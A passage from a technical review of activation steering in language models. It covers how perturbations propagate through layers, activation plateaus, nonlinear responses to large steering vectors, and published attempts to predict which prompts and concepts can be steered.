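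The whole-network figure looks almost constant partly because it is a logarithm divided by the number of layers. Over six layers, a rise from 0.87 to 1.1 increases the total stretch from about 185 to between 700 and 800. That is still far less than the roughly 100 million the trained layers would produce if their most expanded directions lined up perfectly.

Much of the remaining increase comes from growth of the residual stream. Farid's averages imply that the activation's length grew by a factor of about 27 from the first layer to the last in the untrained model, and roughly 100 in the trained one. Relative to this growth, the network stretched its most expanded direction by a factor of about 7 before training and between 4 and 10 after training, a range that reflects rounding in the published figures. By this measure, training hardly changed the maximum growth of a perturbation.

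Farid attributes the falling coherence to the expanded directions of consecutive layers becoming less aligned. Coherence would also fall if alignment stayed poor while every layer came to stretch one direction much more than the rest, and the measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts fit this explanation better. In Llama, the 64 leading output directions of one layer overlapped with the 64 leading input directions of the next no more than expected by chance. In OLMo, the overlap started at chance and doubled during training but remained very low.

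Training also changes how similar a prompt's tokens are to each other, which affects how much a perturbation grows in the theory of random transformers. Farid measured this similarity in GPT-2 by scaling each token's activation to length 1 and taking the length of their average. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it was already 0.81 before the first layer and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. A formula in which tokens start dissimilar and converge would therefore misdescribe the trained model, even if it gave about the right similarity at the end.

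### Why the measurements seem to disagree

The findings are compatible because they concern different directions and measure length in different ways:

| Measurement | Direction | Length compared with | Result in trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues, feed-forward block | Random | Normalized input to the block | Grows in nearly all layers |
| Jaca and colleagues, all layers | Small changes to one token | Original perturbation | Grows, stays level, then shrinks |
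| Farid, single layer | Most expanded | Growth of the activation | About tenfold in the 70M model |
| Farid, whole network | Most expanded | Original perturbation | 700- to 800-fold in the 70M model |
| Fernando and Guitchounts, whole network | All directions | Other directions | About seven dominate in Llama |

As in random transformers, a perturbation can grow while shrinking relative to the activation. Normalization divides both by the same number, so later blocks respond to the perturbation's relative size. This is one reason a steering vector of fixed norm usually has less influence on the activation when added at a late layer, where the residual stream has a larger norm. But a vector added early passes through more layers, and most of it may lie in directions that those layers barely transmit.

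For steering, the most informative measure of size is therefore the chosen vector's gain relative to the activation's growth. Neither the largest singular value nor the effective rank measures this.

### Differences between inputs

Most of these measurements are averages over inputs. An exception is *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), where the Jacobian varies with position around the ring that a model's activations for the seven weekdays form. The study compares several directions of perturbation:

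| Direction of the perturbation | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71× | 6.68× |
| Toward or away from the centre | 1.14× | 1.39× |
| Random, at right angles to the ring's plane | 1.09× | 1.25× |

The gain for the random direction is nearly the same everywhere, much as mean-field theory predicts. Sensitivity to perturbations along the ring, the direction that distinguishes one weekday from another, varies several-fold, though by a factor of only 1.34 in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Some positions on the ring lie between two weekdays, so sensitivity may vary less across natural prompts. But the contrast between random and chosen directions resembles what Rothauge and colleagues found in image networks. Testing a trained model with random vectors could easily miss the variation that matters for steering.

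The low effective rank may add to this variation. In a wide random network, a fixed vector has components in thousands of directions that the network passes on, so differences between inputs average out. If a network instead passed on only seven directions for each input, with equal gain, and these directions were unrelated across inputs, the gain of a fixed vector would be between about 0.7 and 1.2 times its typical value on two-thirds of inputs, and outside that range on the rest. If all inputs shared the same seven directions, this source of variation would disappear. So two models with the same effective rank on every input could differ a great deal in how consistently a vector works across inputs.

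Even an accurate gain for each input would not specify the direction of the response. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) found that swapping the direction of the sideways part of a perturbation, without changing the lengths, could alter a Qwen model's behaviour.

Ostrow and colleagues propose a measure that does take direction into account, which they call context coherence. For a given vector v, it is the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses:

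context coherence = |average of J(x)v| / average of |J(x)v|

Context coherence equals 1 if all inputs respond in the same direction, and 0 if the responses cancel. In the earlier example with two inputs, v = (1, 0) produces the responses (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the context coherence is 0. If four in five inputs give the response (2, 0) and the rest give (−2, 0), it is 0.6.

Ostrow and colleagues measured context coherence for the leading directions of the average Jacobian, after averaging each response over the next 128 tokens. In all four models, these directions had higher coherence than random ones on new text, and coherence declined from the strongest direction to the weaker ones. The directions along which activations vary most also had a large gain compared with random ones, but their coherence followed no such clear order. This matters for steering vectors because a direction that stands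 out in the activations may still act differently in different contexts. Ostrow and colleagues did not measure the context coherence of steering vectors.

Ostrow and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a task in which the correct response reverses with context. A hidden state has two possible values, and each observed symbol shows either the true value or its opposite, depending on a key one token earlier. If both kinds of key are equally common, an ideal predictor responds to the same change in the symbol one way in half of the contexts and the opposite way in the other half, so its context coherence is 0. The transformer's coherence was much higher. The researchers suggest that transformers may be biased toward information that doesn't depend on context. Alternatively, the model may combine the symbol with the key early on, so that its activations then represent the true value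 directly. If so, a vector for the symbol would have opposite effects when applied before that point, while a vector for the true value would transfer well when applied after it.

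## What happens when the perturbation is as large as a steering vector?

A Jacobian gives the response to a very small change, but steering vectors are not small. Jaca and colleagues found an almost proportional response (an exponent of 0.993), but mostly for changes about 0.0004 long. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve steered two models with vectors of length 20 and 211. Lengths in different models aren't strictly comparable, but these vectors are longer by a factor of about 50,000 or more, so the response could easily stop being linear.

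The first-order formula is the beginning of a longer expansion:

effect(x) = a · v·g(x) + (a²/2) · v·H(x)v + …

where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Doubling the strength doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Suppose the first term is +1 and the second is −0.2 at a = 1, and ignore the rest. The effect is then +0.8 at a = 1 but −4.8 at a = 8, so the gradient correctly predicts the sign of weak steering and gets the sign of strong steering wrong.

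In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used second derivatives to estimate how strongly a loss curves as the steering vector changes in different directions. The loss is low when the model's next token signals the target behaviour. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the curvature was 50 to 3,727 times as large in the most curved direction as in the least curved one estimated. The 15 most curved directions typically held only 1% to 5% of a difference-of-means vector's squared length. Yet steering with only the part of the vector in those directions moved most inputs the wrong way in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, and removing that part improved free text in all 25 conditions tested.

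A small part of a vector can evidently do a lot of harm, but this is weaker evidence that the network itself responds nonlinearly. The main term in their second derivative combines the Jacobian from the activation to the logits with the curvature of the softmax. This term would be present even if the network were linear, so the most curved directions may just be those with the highest gain. Removing these directions also hardly changed the effect on the next token, so they can't explain most of the anti-steerable questions that Tan and Braun found, since both papers measured next-token logits.

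### Activation plateaus

More direct evidence comes from experiments that increase a perturbation step by step and record the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took an activation h from an early layer of GPT-2 small, at the last token of a ten-token text. They rotated it toward a random direction without changing its length:

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · |h| · u

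where α is the angle and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to h. Keeping the length fixed makes sense because normalization discards most information about length. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, also finds that behaviour depends mainly on an activation's direction.

In Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment, the model's output barely changed until the activation had rotated by about 40°, which moved it by 2|h| sin 20°, or 68% of its length. When they started from a random vector instead of a real activation, the output did not stay nearly constant at first. They called the region around a real activation an activation plateau.

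They also reported that the output changes sooner when moving toward another real activation than in a random direction. They later lost some confidence in this comparison because Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that it depends on how one chooses the random directions. The existence of plateaus doesn't depend on this comparison.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line between the activations of two prompts, A and B:

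h(t) = A + t(B − A), with t from 0 to 1

Janiak and colleagues patched h(t) into the model after the first layer and measured how far the final activation had moved from its value for A. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the curve of this distance against t was flat, then jumped, then was flat again. The logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve. For two sentences that differed only in whether they said "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the distance curve was close to a straight line. They conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, while similar ones often share a region.

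They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) used example pairs of prompts to look for the source of the jump in GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus slightly flatter and the jump slightly sharper. Holding the attention outputs constant along the path between two prompts made little difference, but holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same curves. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were small on the plateaus and peaked at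 the jump.

### Why a random network has no plateaus

Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in randomly initialized models. For wide fully connected networks, the theory rules out plateaus.

The recursion for the correlation c between two inputs gives c after a layer as a sum of powers of c before it, with nonnegative coefficients. This function curves upward for correlations between 0 and 1, so 1 − c after the layer, which is proportional to the squared distance between the activations, grows more and more slowly as 1 − c before the layer increases. The same holds after any number of layers. The gain is therefore largest for the smallest perturbations and can only fall as they get larger, whereas on a plateau the gain is low for the smallest perturbations and high for larger ones.

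A wide ReLU layer at the edge of chaos shrinks a 10° angle between two activations to 9.8° and a 60° angle to 52.5°. It shrinks the larger angle more, so stacking such layers can't create a flat region followed by a jump.

Plateaus are therefore learned. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) support this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, where they compare pairs of activations in newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Between two natural activations they usually found a barrier, a zone where the layers push nearby activations apart. They found none between synthetic activations with statistics similar to those of natural ones. Barrier height distinguished the two kinds of pairs almost perfectly in all models.

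A calculation with random weights might still approximate the gain inside a plateau, but it can't predict effects that depend on crossing the plateau's edge, because nothing in the calculation corresponds to that edge.

### Which directions leave a plateau soonest?

If plateaus were equally wide in all directions, the strength needed to leave one would not depend on the steering vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether directions that stand for concepts have a special status. They expected this because of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so every active feature causes some interference along the others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress the interference but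 let the features through, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call feature-specific error correction.

They built contrastive directions for 33 concepts, such as gender, sentiment, French and Python. Like most steering vectors, these directions are differences of means. They rotated activations at layer 2 toward a direction and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum distance produced by the less effective one.

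They then rotated toward mixtures of the two directions. With φ for the mixing angle (0° is purely the first direction, 90° purely the second) and α₁ and α₂ for the two directions' own plateau-breaking angles, they fitted the plateau-breaking angle α of each mixture to

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. When p = 2, it is an ordinary ellipse, and a mixture of the two directions leaves the plateau at the same rescaled distance as either direction alone. When p is above 2, the curve bulges outward, and mixtures travel further before leaving the plateau. As p grows toward infinity, the curve approaches a rectangle, and the plateau ends only when the component along either direction reaches that direction's threshold.

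Assuming the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction. The last column applies this to the median exponents in Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions | Mean p | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Found by maximizing the response (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
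| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The mean for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layer, threshold, token position or measure of response, and when they used five other models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean fell steadily to 2 as they rotated the contrastive directions toward random ones.

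The exponent is relevant to signal propagation because a Jacobian gives p = 2. If the response to v is Jv, its squared length is a weighted sum of squares, plus a cross term if the responses to the two directions aren't at right angles. If the two responses partly cancelled, the cross term could make p look slightly larger than 2 for one pair. But there is no obvious reason for responses to cancel for contrastive pairs in general and not for random ones, so the result is good evidence of a nonlinear response that favours particular directions. The effect is small, since an even mixture of two concepts needs to go only about 5% further than either concept alone.

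The true exponent may be higher than the one measured in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their method on a two-layer network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. Its features are known, and along them p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions that had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the features, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, so the values in language models could be low because the feature directions were estimated imperfectly. The small network differs too much from a language model for its exact numbers to mean much. In preliminary work, they also searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

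It also isn't certain that plateaus exist to correct errors. They could reflect a more general robustness, or a tendency to move unusual activations back toward the region natural activations occupy. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that plateaus don't require superposition.

The size of the response varied greatly between the 30 texts, and this variation was common to all directions. This is the most interesting observation for transfer, although the experiment was designed to average it out. Some inputs seem to respond more strongly to almost any perturbation, as an input-specific gain would describe. Mean-field theory predicts hardly any such variation in a wide random network. Because the exponent comes from medians over texts, it shows that a type of direction is special on a typical input, but not that a particular vector leaves the plateau at the same angle on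 every input.

### Steering vectors and natural changes

Shih and colleagues compared a steering vector with the change that the model itself makes when it performs a task. They had a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate from English to Spanish, using prompts with ten worked examples. In the correct prompts, each word was paired with its right answer, such as "dog" with "perro". In the shuffled prompts, the same answers were paired with the wrong words.

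The steering vector was a function vector made from the outputs of selected attention heads, averaged over correct prompts. They added it to the last token of 64 new shuffled prompts, at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama. For comparison, they patched activations from the matching correct prompt into the last token, either at that block alone or at that block and every later one. They scored each intervention by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer over an alternative, as a fraction of the gain from patching all the blocks:

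| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full length, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen (211 against 2.7) and 26 times as long in Llama (20 against 0.78). Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model would naturally have.

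This conclusion seems right, but the failure of the shortened vectors is not evidence of a plateau. If the response were linear, shortening the Qwen vector by a factor of 77 would reduce its effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. In Llama, a linear response would give 0.032, about twice the measured 0.017. A plateau could explain that difference, but the difference is small compared with the full effect. These figures are averages over prompts, and measurements at only two lengths can't show whether the effect jumps somewhere between them on individual prompts.

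The one-block patch failed because it left all earlier tokens unchanged, so later layers could still get information about the shuffled examples from them. The failure shows that the last token at that block doesn't hold enough information about the task, not that the model ignores natural-sized changes in general.

Whether the direction of such a large vector matters depends on the model. In Llama, the intended past-tense vector had an effect of 0.824, while four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, three other vectors derived from the model's activations had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, slightly more than the intended vector, and a random vector had an effect of 0.175. Testing only the intended vector in Qwen would have wrongly suggested that it was specific to the past tense.

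Two further tests suggest that the vectors don't put the model into a lasting task state. Subtracting the vector a few layers after adding it eliminated its task-specific effect. When Shih and colleagues changed which labels the model should answer with, the unsteered models followed the new rule, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match. Part of the effect stayed tied to the old label, so the vector would fail to transfer to prompts where that label is wrong.

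### An edit that later computation uses

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues made a much more targeted edit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they changed the layer 12 activation to encode the opposite value but left the text as it was. The edit was the difference between the average activations for the two states, restricted to 16 directions.

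The model then applied the next move to the edited state instead of the written one. The next hidden bit matched the edited state 80% of the time on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly. A fine-tuned Mistral model reached 93% and 94%. Shih and colleagues call such a location a register, after the small memory cells in a processor.

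A function vector for the first version of the task had a success rate comparable to the register edit's, at 64%. But it was 2.2 times as long as the register edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the register's 16 directions.

The register edit works even though it is only as large as the difference between two states that occur naturally in the model. A change of that size can therefore be enough if it is made where later layers read the relevant variable. The experiment also shows that whether an input seems anti-steerable can depend on how the effect is measured. Changing the hidden bit from 0 to 1 makes the next bit 1 after some moves and 0 after others, so the edit has opposite effects on the next bit for different inputs, even though the model computes from the edited state on most of them.

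### How a linear response can coexist with plateaus

The findings on very small perturbations and on plateaus are compatible because a plateau has a slight slope. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) recorded response curves for 1,000 activations in GPT-2 small. Each curve began as a straight line with a low slope, which they identify with the plateau, and then rose sharply. Jaca and colleagues' exponent describes the shape of such a curve near zero and is close to 1 whether the slope is high or low.

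A gradient at the natural activation therefore measures the slope on the plateau. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 per unit of length on the plateau and jumps by 3 at its edge, 20 units away. For a vector of length 25, the gradient predicts an effect of 0.25, but the true effect is about 3.25. Attribution patching would also miss the jump if a patch crossed an edge.

At very large strengths, the normalized sum of h and a·v points almost in the direction of v. If a·v is ten times as long as h and at right angles to it, the sum is within 6° of v whatever the input is. Finlayson and colleagues noticed that for very long activations, a stack of layers adds nearly the same vector regardless of the input. Extreme steering could therefore affect different inputs in much the same way, but only because it erases most of what the steered position encodes about them. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*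 (2026), a theoretical analysis, predicts a limited range of useful strengths, beyond which the model's predictions collapse onto a few tokens.

### Could the distance to an edge explain failures?

Suppose a vector of length 20 points toward the edge of a plateau on two inputs. The edge is 15 units away on the first input and 25 on the second, so the vector has a large effect on the first and almost none on the second. The two inputs could have the same Jacobian at their natural activations, so no gain or gradient measured there would distinguish them.

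Giglemiani and colleagues' data suggest that such differences are realistic. When they moved from one natural activation toward another, the steepest part of the curve came at an average distance of 20.6 (standard deviation 5.2). If these distances are normally distributed, a push of length 15 gets past the steepest point in about 14% of cases, one of length 20 in about 45%, and one of length 26 in about 85%. But each case had its own direction and starting point, so the spread for one fixed vector could be smaller or larger.

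The distance from an activation to an edge more easily explains why a vector does nothing on some inputs than why it backfires on others. Explaining why it backfires also requires knowing what lies beyond the edge, because the same vector might move one activation into a region where the model gives the desired answer and another into a region where it gives the opposite answer.

Some steering results are consistent with this account. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at normal strengths. Those prompts may be far from an edge, or they may just have a low slope. In the same paper, a strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* finds that the useful range of strengths differs between prompts, and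 that some concepts go from too little effect to too much within a narrow range.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how refusal varied with steering strength in ordinary chat and when the model acts as an agent with tools. The strength that produced half of the maximum effect rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. In all five cases that allowed the comparison, shifting the chat curve along the strength axis fitted the agent curve better than rescaling its height. The same vector had a larger effect in the agent setting at some strengths and a smaller effect at others, so a test at a single strength can be misleading.

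If the context changes the distance to an edge, we would expect a sideways shift. But each point on Pinto's curves is a share of replies, and that share could also shift if the unsteered model starts closer to refusing in one context. Pinto tested this second explanation and rejected it because it predicted the wrong sign or size of shift. The curves compare contexts rather than individual prompts, so they don't show whether the prompts that resist steering have distant edges.

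Finlayson and colleagues come closest to using the distance on individual inputs. They found separate regions for English, Chinese and Greek, with English spanning by far the largest range of angles. To steer from English to Chinese, they chose a strength for each activation that would move it into the Chinese region. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength. Knowing where the regions lie evidently helps, but these averages don't show that a fixed strength failed mainly on the activations furthest from the edge.

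None of these studies measured the distance to an edge along an ordinary steering vector for many prompts and checked whether those distances were related to which prompts fail. One difficulty is defining the edge. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) points out that a region where the output stays effectively unchanged depends on how one measures the output and how much change one tolerates.

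A more practical difficulty is that the obvious way to find the edge, steering each prompt at many strengths, already reveals whether steering works. The distance to the edge would be a useful predictor only if it could be found with less computation. The Jacobian at the natural activation is poorly suited to this because it describes the plateau's slope, not its width. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest working out which feed-forward neurons would have to switch on or off to make the Jacobian large. That may be hard, because Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of neurons switch along a path that crosses only one edge.

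## Do measures of propagation predict which interventions will work?

A measure that predicts steering can rank concepts, layers, directions or prompts. Only a ranking of prompts for a fixed vector is directly relevant to transfer across inputs, and most published predictors rank something else.

### Reading the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues ran the largest test, in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. They chose 150 concepts, 50 at each of three levels. Low-level concepts concern form, such as emojis or uppercase. Mid-level concepts concern manner, such as a formal tone, and high-level ones concern personas and topics. They steered three small models toward every concept on the same 50 prompts, using difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe vectors at 18. A probe vector consists of the weights of a linear classifier that detects the concept. They generated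 about 1.4 million replies (150 concepts × 50 prompts × 63 combinations of vector type and strength × 3 models).

A language model then labelled each reply as under-steered if it answered the prompt but lacked the concept, over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, or successful if it answered the prompt and showed the concept. In a sample of 600 replies, these labels agreed well with human ones (Cohen's kappa 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the unsteered reply already showed the concept.

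| Model | Success, difference of means | Success, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

These rates appear to be averages over all strengths, including many that were much too weak or too strong. As strength increases, under-steering becomes steadily rarer and over-steering more common, so the success rate rises and then falls. Low-level concepts were the hardest to steer. With difference-of-means vectors in Gemma, steering succeeded 12% of the time for low-level concepts, compared with 30% for mid-level and 27% for high-level concepts.

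The useful range of strengths differed a great deal between concepts and less between prompts. The smaller difference between prompts is limited evidence for transfer, because the comparison combines each prompt's results for all the concepts, which hides cases where one vector works well on a prompt and another doesn't. Braun's results suggest that such cases are common. The labels also don't distinguish a vector that has no effect from one that has the opposite of the intended effect, since the concept is missing from the reply either way.

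To predict the labels, Fan and colleagues generated the first few tokens with steering, then ran the same tokens through the model without it. The text is identical in both runs, so any difference between the steered activation h̃ and the unsteered activation h comes from the vector. They compared the two at up to six tokens into the reply and up to 15 layers after the intervention, using four main measures:

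| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation alignment | cos(h̃ − h, v) | Whether the change still points along the steering vector |
| Steering affinity | cos(h̃, v) | Whether the steered activation points along the vector |
| Deviation norm | \|h̃ − h\| | Length of the change |
| Directional similarity | cos(h̃, h) | How much of the original direction remains |

They added measures of how these quantities change from token to token, as well as the steering strength and the length of v. A set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, predicted the label. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages over the three labels. With difference-of-means vectors, the score was about 0.80 for new combinations of prompts and known concepts, and 0.69 to 0.72 for 30 concepts that were absent from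 the training data. With probe vectors, it was 0.68 to 0.74 for the new combinations and 0.65 to 0.69 for the absent concepts. The classifier identified around 90% of over-steered replies but mislabelled 20% to 37% of successes as under-steered.

### Direction mattered more than size

Deviation alignment and steering affinity accounted for most of the classifier's predictive weight in all three models, and the length of the change accounted for much less. The first two generated tokens accounted for over 75% of the weight, but no single layer had much more weight than the others.

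This result bears on signal propagation because the gain of a steering vector is roughly the deviation norm divided by a·|v|. The classifier therefore had enough information to reconstruct the gain, but it relied more on direction. In a wide random network with skip connections, gain and direction would carry nearly the same information. Each layer's response is nearly at right angles to v, so the part of the perturbation along v keeps its length while the rest grows, and the cosine between the change and v is about one over the gain. If direction adds information in a trained model, that information probably comes from something the weights have learned.

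However, direction and size are not fully separate here, because steering affinity also depends on size. If h and v are at right angles and a·v is half as long as h, the steered activation has a cosine of 0.45 with v. The cosine rises to 0.71 when a·v and h have equal length. Decision trees also split on one number at a time, which makes a raw length harder to use than a cosine. But directional similarity measures the size of the change relative to the activation, which avoids this problem of scale, and it also had little weight.

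Deviation alignment also differs from alignment with the sensitivity vector. It measures whether the later layers have turned the perturbation away from v, but not whether the result raises the desired score, so a perturbation can keep its direction and still lower that score.

The most revealing comparison is with a classifier that had only the steering strength and the length of the vector. The scores below are macro-F1 × 100:

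| Model and vector | Known concepts, all features | Known concepts, strength and length only | New concepts, all features | New concepts, strength and length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, difference of means | 79.9 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| Gemma, difference of means | 81.0 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 52.0 |
| Llama, difference of means | 79.6 | 78.1 | 72.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen, probe | 74.2 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
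| Gemma, probe | 70.4 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama, probe | 68.4 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 57.6 |

Each concept's vector has a different length, so the trees can probably identify a known concept by its length and learn which strengths worked for it. In Llama, using only strength and length worked about as well as using all the features. Neither contains information about the prompt, so much of the high score on known concepts may reflect the concept and the strength rather than the prompt.

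That shortcut doesn't work for new concepts, where the other features added 8 to 17 points. This is the best evidence so far that measuring propagation helps predict steering. The four main measures, which include deviation alignment and directional similarity, alone matched or beat the full set in four of the six cases. A simpler classifier that used a single steered activation did well on known concepts but lost 9 to 13 points on new ones. Measures of how a vector changes the activations seem to generalize better than the activations themselves.

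Still, the scores combine results across prompts, concepts and strengths. A classifier could reach 0.7 on new concepts by detecting when a vector is too weak or too strong, even if it can't predict which prompts the vector will fail on. The direct test of transfer would be to score the classifier on prompts that all received the same vector at the same strength.

The measurements also come from a model that is already being steered, so part of the outcome may be visible. If the aim is a reply in Chinese, or one that begins with "Let me", the first two tokens are almost enough to tell whether the steering worked. The classifier is therefore partly detecting success instead of predicting it. It is still useful for Fan and colleagues' purpose of finding a good strength for each prompt. By trying the 20 most promising strengths, they found one that worked about 98% as often as an exhaustive search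 did, while generating only 11% as many tokens.

### Which concepts and layers can be steered?

Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final normalization and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. This gives the next token the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which this token is already the right answer. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile combines it with a measure of gain and a measure of nonlinearly encoded information.

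To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 families of prompts that all share one format. Each family has two one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and about 88 prompts per answer. Across 23 or 24 of these families, depending on the model, the highest accessibility at any layer correlated with the largest increase that steering produced in the target's probability. These are the rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 mentioned earlier, from five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Among families with different formats, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

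Part of the high correlation comes from concepts with near-zero accessibility and steering effect. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. Each of these subsets has only 9 to 14 families.

Vector length may explain some of the rest. Billa added each difference-of-means vector without rescaling it. Of ten families with detailed results, the two that barely responded to steering had vectors of length 13.9 (odd and even numbers) and 2.4 (natural and artificial things). The other eight had lengths of 38 to 149. A longer vector might have worked for these two concepts too, although the direction for odd and even numbers also pointed away from the target word. When it was projected onto the vocabulary, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd".

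In the first-order formula, the logit lens replaces the Jacobian J(x) with the identity matrix. Leaving normalization aside, the predicted effect of v on a token's score is the product of v and that token's output vector, whatever the input. That product alone correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. Because it leaves out J(x), this predictor works best near the end of the network, where propagation matters least. In Gemma, accessibility for five main families of factual and pattern-completion prompts was zero until around layer 17, and steering at the middle layer had no effect. At layer 22 of 26, a vector for "Paris" changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France".

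The success of late layers probably doesn't generalize to all kinds of steering. Panickssery and colleagues got good results for personality traits at layer 13 of 32. For refusal, Billa had to switch to measuring how well the steering direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and found that steering already worked at the middle layer.

### Gain and failures on single prompts

Billa also measured gain directly, by adding small random perturbations to the activation, each 1% of its length, and recording the change in the logits:

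λ = average of |change in logits| / |perturbation|

Across the 26 layers of Gemma, the rank correlations with the steering effect were as follows:

| Prompts | Linear accessibility | Gain λ |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| Sequences | +0.81 | −0.83 |
| Arithmetic | +0.72 | −0.99 |
| Analogies | +0.87 | −0.92 |
| Geography | +0.76 | −0.73 |

Steering worked worst where the gain was highest. Billa interprets a high gain as a sign of an unstable representation, in which steering has unpredictable effects, but depth could also explain the whole pattern. A perturbation at an early layer has a high gain because it passes through more layers and starts where the residual stream has a smaller norm. The answer also isn't yet accessible at that depth. For arithmetic, the gain (λ) fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24 as accessibility rose from 0 to 0.64. After controlling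 for depth, the pooled correlation for accessibility was still 0.51, but Billa gives no corresponding figure for gain. Billa also measured gain with random perturbations, which can miss differences in sensitivity that matter for a chosen vector.

An appendix to Billa's paper comes closest to comparing gain with failures on individual prompts. It takes the prompts on which steering failed to make the target the most likely token, computes five measurements for each, including λ, and groups similar prompts automatically. The shares vary among the three families with enough data:

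| Type of failure | Share of failures | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | Activation lies on the opposite side along the steering direction |
| Looks like a success | 10–35% | All measurements match those of successful prompts |
| "Chaotic regime" | 10–27% | High gain, activation far from the average |
| Low engagement | about 10% | Very low gain, weak trace of the concept |

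There is little evidence linking the "chaotic regime" to signal propagation theory, despite the name. The grouping includes only failures, so to learn whether a high gain predicts failure, one would also need to know how often prompts with a high gain succeed. Some failures had an unusually low gain, and many had nothing unusual about them. In the largest group, the problem seems to be where the activation starts, which λ doesn't measure.

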